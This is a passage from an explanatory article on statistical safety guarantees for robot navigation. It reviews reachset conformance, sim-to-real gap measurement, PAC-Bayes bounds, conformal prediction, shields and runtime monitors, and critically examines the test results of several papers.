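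The arm's controllers are conventional, and the study doesn't involve navigation. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) extends the approach to robots that touch things, where the motion changes abruptly on contact, and tests it on two robots with three degrees of freedom. For a wheeled robot, the same procedure could supply the disturbance range for a problem like NAV, but the procedure would need new recordings whenever the floor, the load or the tyres changed. If the robot in the example braked at only 0.7 m/s² on a smoother floor, it would need 0.71 metres to stop, and the proof for 0.625 metres would no longer hold.

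### Measuring the gap by random sampling

Conformance gives no probability that the next recording will also fit. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, get one by choosing the test cases at random. They send the robot to a random position, give it a random command, and compare where it ends up with the model's prediction for one time step. After N such tests, the largest discrepancy they have seen is their estimate of the gap, Λ. A new random test then exceeds Λ with probability at most ε, with confidence

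1 − (1 − ε)^N.

This is the calculation behind the 3/n rule for collision-free runs. With 600 tests, there is 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of discrepancies exceed Λ, but with 100 tests that limit rises to 3%.

Akella and colleagues add a random error of size up to Λ to the model at every simulated step. Subtracting Λ from the safety margin would be enough for a single step, but errors can add up over many steps. Before running the controller on the robot, they adjust it until it passes hundreds of random scenarios in this noisier simulation, which gives 95% confidence that it succeeds in at least 99% of such scenarios.

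They tested this on two kinds of robot, both modelled as a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns. The first was a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely. It had to reach one of three goals among ten fixed obstacles and three other moving robots. The second was a four-legged robot, tested among five fixed obstacles.

| Robot | Tests to measure the gap | Guarantee for one step (95% confidence) | Navigation runs | Failures |
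|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotarium robot | 600 | error within Λ at least 99.5% of the time | 40 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 100 | error within Λ at least 97% of the time | 10 | 0 |

The check on the Robotarium used 2,400 measurements, including the first 600, which had produced the estimate of the gap. The estimate was indeed larger than 99.5% of the 2,400.

The results are good, but the guarantee covers only one step, and the navigation task allows up to 200. If 0.5% of errors exceeded Λ, independently of each other, 63% of 200-step runs would contain at least one such error. One such error wouldn't necessarily cause a crash, but the simulation never includes errors larger than Λ.

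The simulation also draws a new random error at every step, so errors in different directions partly cancel, but a worn wheel pulls the real robot the same way each time. A hundred independent errors of one centimetre typically add up to about ten centimetres, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a metre. So, strictly speaking, the 99% applies to the noisy simulation and not to the robot.

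In the Robotarium, the size of the gap probably made up for this, because a controller that can handle so much added error has a large margin. Λ, which combines errors in position (metres) and heading (radians), was 0.198. In one step of 0.033 seconds, the modelled robot can drive at most 0.7 centimetres and turn at most 0.1 radians, so the added error could be larger than the movement.

The method only requires running the controller, so it would work with a neural network, although Akella and colleagues don't describe their controller as one. It assumes that the robot's true position can be measured and that the robot keeps behaving as it did during the random tests. The 40 successful runs on their own are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%, and the ten runs of the four-legged robot with a rate of up to 26%.

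### Bounds for rooms the robot has not seen

Conformance and gap measurement deal with the robot's motion. A new building also has different furniture, lighting and walls, and nobody can specify the full range of possible rooms. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats whole rooms as random samples. It trains a policy in some rooms and calculates a lower bound on the policy's average performance in new rooms of the same kind.

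The calculation uses a theorem from PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It applies to a collection of policies from which the robot draws one at random before each run. Let P₀ be the probability distribution over policies after a first training stage, and P the distribution after fine-tuning in N sample rooms. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those rooms,

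average success in new rooms ≥ average success in the N rooms − √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N)).

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far fine-tuning has moved the distribution. It is there because a policy that has changed a lot to suit the sample rooms may have adapted to their peculiarities. Hsu and colleagues set δ to 0.01. Even if fine-tuning changed nothing, the amount subtracted would be 19 percentage points for 100 rooms, 6.6 for 1,000 and 2.2 for 10,000. (They use a slightly tighter version of the formula.)

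The policy steers the robot using camera images. A second policy, the backup, learns only to stay clear of obstacles, and a network learns to predict how close the robot will come to them after each action. If the predicted clearance is below a threshold, usually ten centimetres, the backup takes over. This shield is learned, and there is no proof that its predictions are right. The theorem doesn't need one, because it is based on what happens to the robot, whatever the cause.

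The first stage used 500 simulated rooms with random furniture. The second stage, called "Lab", was also simulated. The table shows the guaranteed share of runs without a collision and the share in new simulated rooms of the same kind.

| Type of room | Lab rooms | Guaranteed | Measured in new simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| Simple | 1,000 | 91.1% | 95.4% |
| Simple | 2,000 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
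| Densely furnished | 100 | 41.2% | 58.3% |
| Densely furnished | 1,000 | 63.0% | 70.9% |
| Realistic layouts | 1,000 | 70.8% | 79.4% |

Training in more rooms brought the guarantee closer to the robot's actual safety, both in the simple rooms and among dense furniture. It made the robot safer only among dense furniture.

Hsu and colleagues then moved the policies trained on realistic layouts to a Ghost Spirit, a four-legged robot with a stereo camera. They chose ten places in a university building and ran each policy three times in each.

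| Method | Guaranteed safe | Safe in 30 physical runs | Guaranteed to reach the goal | Reached the goal in 30 physical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded policies | 70.8% | 26 | 70.1% | 23 |
| Same approach without a shield | 30.4% | 13 | 29.7% | 13 |
| SQRL, an earlier method with a learned safety check | none | 20 | none | 20 |

The shielded robot had four collisions and failed to finish three runs. All three unfinished runs were in the same room, where the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the middle. The robot reached the goal there when the threshold was lowered from ten centimetres to five, but in simulation the lower threshold reduced the overall success rate from 78.6% to 67.8%.

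Hsu and colleagues say the physical results validate the guarantee. The results are consistent with it, but 26 safe runs out of 30 are also consistent with a true safety rate anywhere from about 69% to 96%. Runs in the same place tend to end the same way, so the real uncertainty is larger. The team also picked the ten places for their similarity to the simulated rooms, whereas the theorem requires a random sample.

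The main gap is between the simulated Lab rooms and the rooms in which the robot works. The theorem assumes that both come from the same distribution, so it guarantees nothing about a physical building unless the simulator reproduces such buildings faithfully. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that a certificate is still useful if conditions differ slightly. They suggest that companies with large test sites could do the second stage in real rooms, which would remove much of the problem. This would take at least a few hundred rooms, and the guarantee would still be about averages. For example, a robot can crash in a quarter of its runs and still satisfy the bound for realistic layouts.

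### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs much less data because its guarantee is weaker. Suppose engineers compare a robot's estimated distance to an obstacle with the true distance 99 times. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th, say 12 centimetres. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it will be no larger than 12 centimetres with probability at least 95%. The robot can then stay an extra 12 centimetres away from obstacles.

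The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 measurements the engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a margin that is too small. Hsu and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer PAC-Bayes bounds, which hold with high confidence for the data actually collected. The 95% also applies to only one new measurement. The chance that the errors in ten independent measurements all stay within the margin could be as low as 60%.

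*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates a simulated robot's depth sensor on 5,000 examples with a target of 95%. The robot reached its goal in 96.1% of trials, more often than with any competing method, and a version without proper calibration collided. The 95% target applies to sensor errors rather than whole runs, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 96.1% success rate.

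A physical robot may be tested in conditions that differ from those used for calibration. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) uses a Jackal robot with a camera that identifies objects and keeps 1.5 metres from people, 1.25 metres from cars, and one metre from motorcycles and trees. With target probabilities of 90%, 95% and 99%, the robot drove 24.4, 24.9 and 25.8 metres, so raising the target from 90% to 99% added less than 6% to the distance on this course. But the paper states that the calibration data came from different conditions and that this causes a distribution shift, so the 99% setting made the robot more careful without ensuring 99% safety.

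People make the problem harder because they react to the robot. If it keeps a larger distance, they may walk differently from the people in the calibration data. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) trains a network to choose the safety margin while the robot moves among people. The robot didn't quite meet its 99% target, which the paper attributes to errors in that network. The paper warns that the method will perform worse if behaviour differs from the training data, and concludes that in practice the method can't fully guarantee safety.

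A robot can instead adjust the margin as it goes, according to how wrong its recent predictions were. *CoCoNav* (2026) does this in crowds. With eight pedestrians and conditions that differed from the original data, the robot always reached its goal, in 28.8 seconds on average, compared with 58.6 seconds for one of the other conformal methods. The planner first relaxes the safety constraints to find a path and then checks the result. With strict constraints throughout, the robot took 46.8 seconds. With relaxed constraints and no check, it took 26.8 seconds but left the least clearance, 0.52 metres. Because the margin is corrected only after predictions have been wrong, this approach suits gradual changes, but the robot may hit the first person who suddenly runs.

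### Shields and safety margins on physical robots

Many developers leave a margin for differences between the simulator and the real world without measuring how large it should be. In *SEA-Nav* (2026), a four-legged robot learns to cross cluttered ten-by-ten-metre rooms with a shield based on a barrier function. The simulator makes the collision shapes slightly larger than the real ones to give the real robot extra clearance. Training takes about an hour on one graphics card, so this precaution adds almost no computing time. However, it provides no stated probability of avoiding a collision, and it doesn't help if the robot fails to detect an obstacle.

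*Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023) tests a shield meant to protect both the robot and the person walking behind it, who can hit an obstacle that the robot has passed. The shield predicts both paths and discourages actions that lead to a collision. In an ideal simulator, switching it on after training raised the share of collision-free runs from 32% to 92%. With noisy sensors, training the policy with a mild version of the shield worked better, so that the policy could adapt to the corrections.

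The physical test had two scenarios, with curtains and large boxes that were absent from training. The unshielded policy failed in both, while the shielded one got around the obstacles. Its success with unfamiliar objects is encouraging, but two scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### Checking the assumptions while the robot drives

All these methods use data collected in advance, so they cannot detect when the data have gone out of date. A runtime monitor can detect this. It is a program that checks the system against a written rule as it runs and raises an alarm when the rule is broken. The conformance test is a natural rule to use, since it requires the robot's latest measurement to lie within the set that the model predicted for it.

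In the braking example with W = 0.2, the robot should have travelled between 0.35 and 0.40 metres after half a second. On the smoother floor, where it brakes at only 0.7 metres per second squared, it has travelled 0.41 metres. The monitor can therefore detect that the proof no longer applies, provided it measures position to within about a centimetre. If the obstacle is 0.65 metres from where braking began, the alarm comes too late, because the robot is already braking as hard as it can and will still hit the obstacle at 0.3 metres per second. The alarm is useful for the next approach, when driving at 0.93 metres per second instead of 1 would be slow enough. Feng and colleagues' adaptive shields also update their limits from measurements, but they narrow limits that start wide, whereas here the limits have to widen.

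*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a physical test of monitors on a robot arm that grasps space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements, on matters such as choosing a valid grasping point and avoiding collisions. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits on the physical arm. In another of the workshop's case studies, a monitor tracked the distance between an overhead warehouse robot and a human worker, but only in simulation.

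These monitors check requirements rather than the assumptions of a particular proof, and neither robot drives with a learned policy. Lin and colleagues' monitor for the F1/10 car is closer to what a navigation proof requires, though it checks for an approaching crash instead of a faulty lidar beam.

A monitor for faulty beams would need a second source of information, because a beam that falsely indicates open space gives the same reading as one that passes through an open door. The robot could check the reading against a map, a camera or a bumper. However, a map is out of date once someone moves the furniture, and a bumper detects a closed door only on contact.
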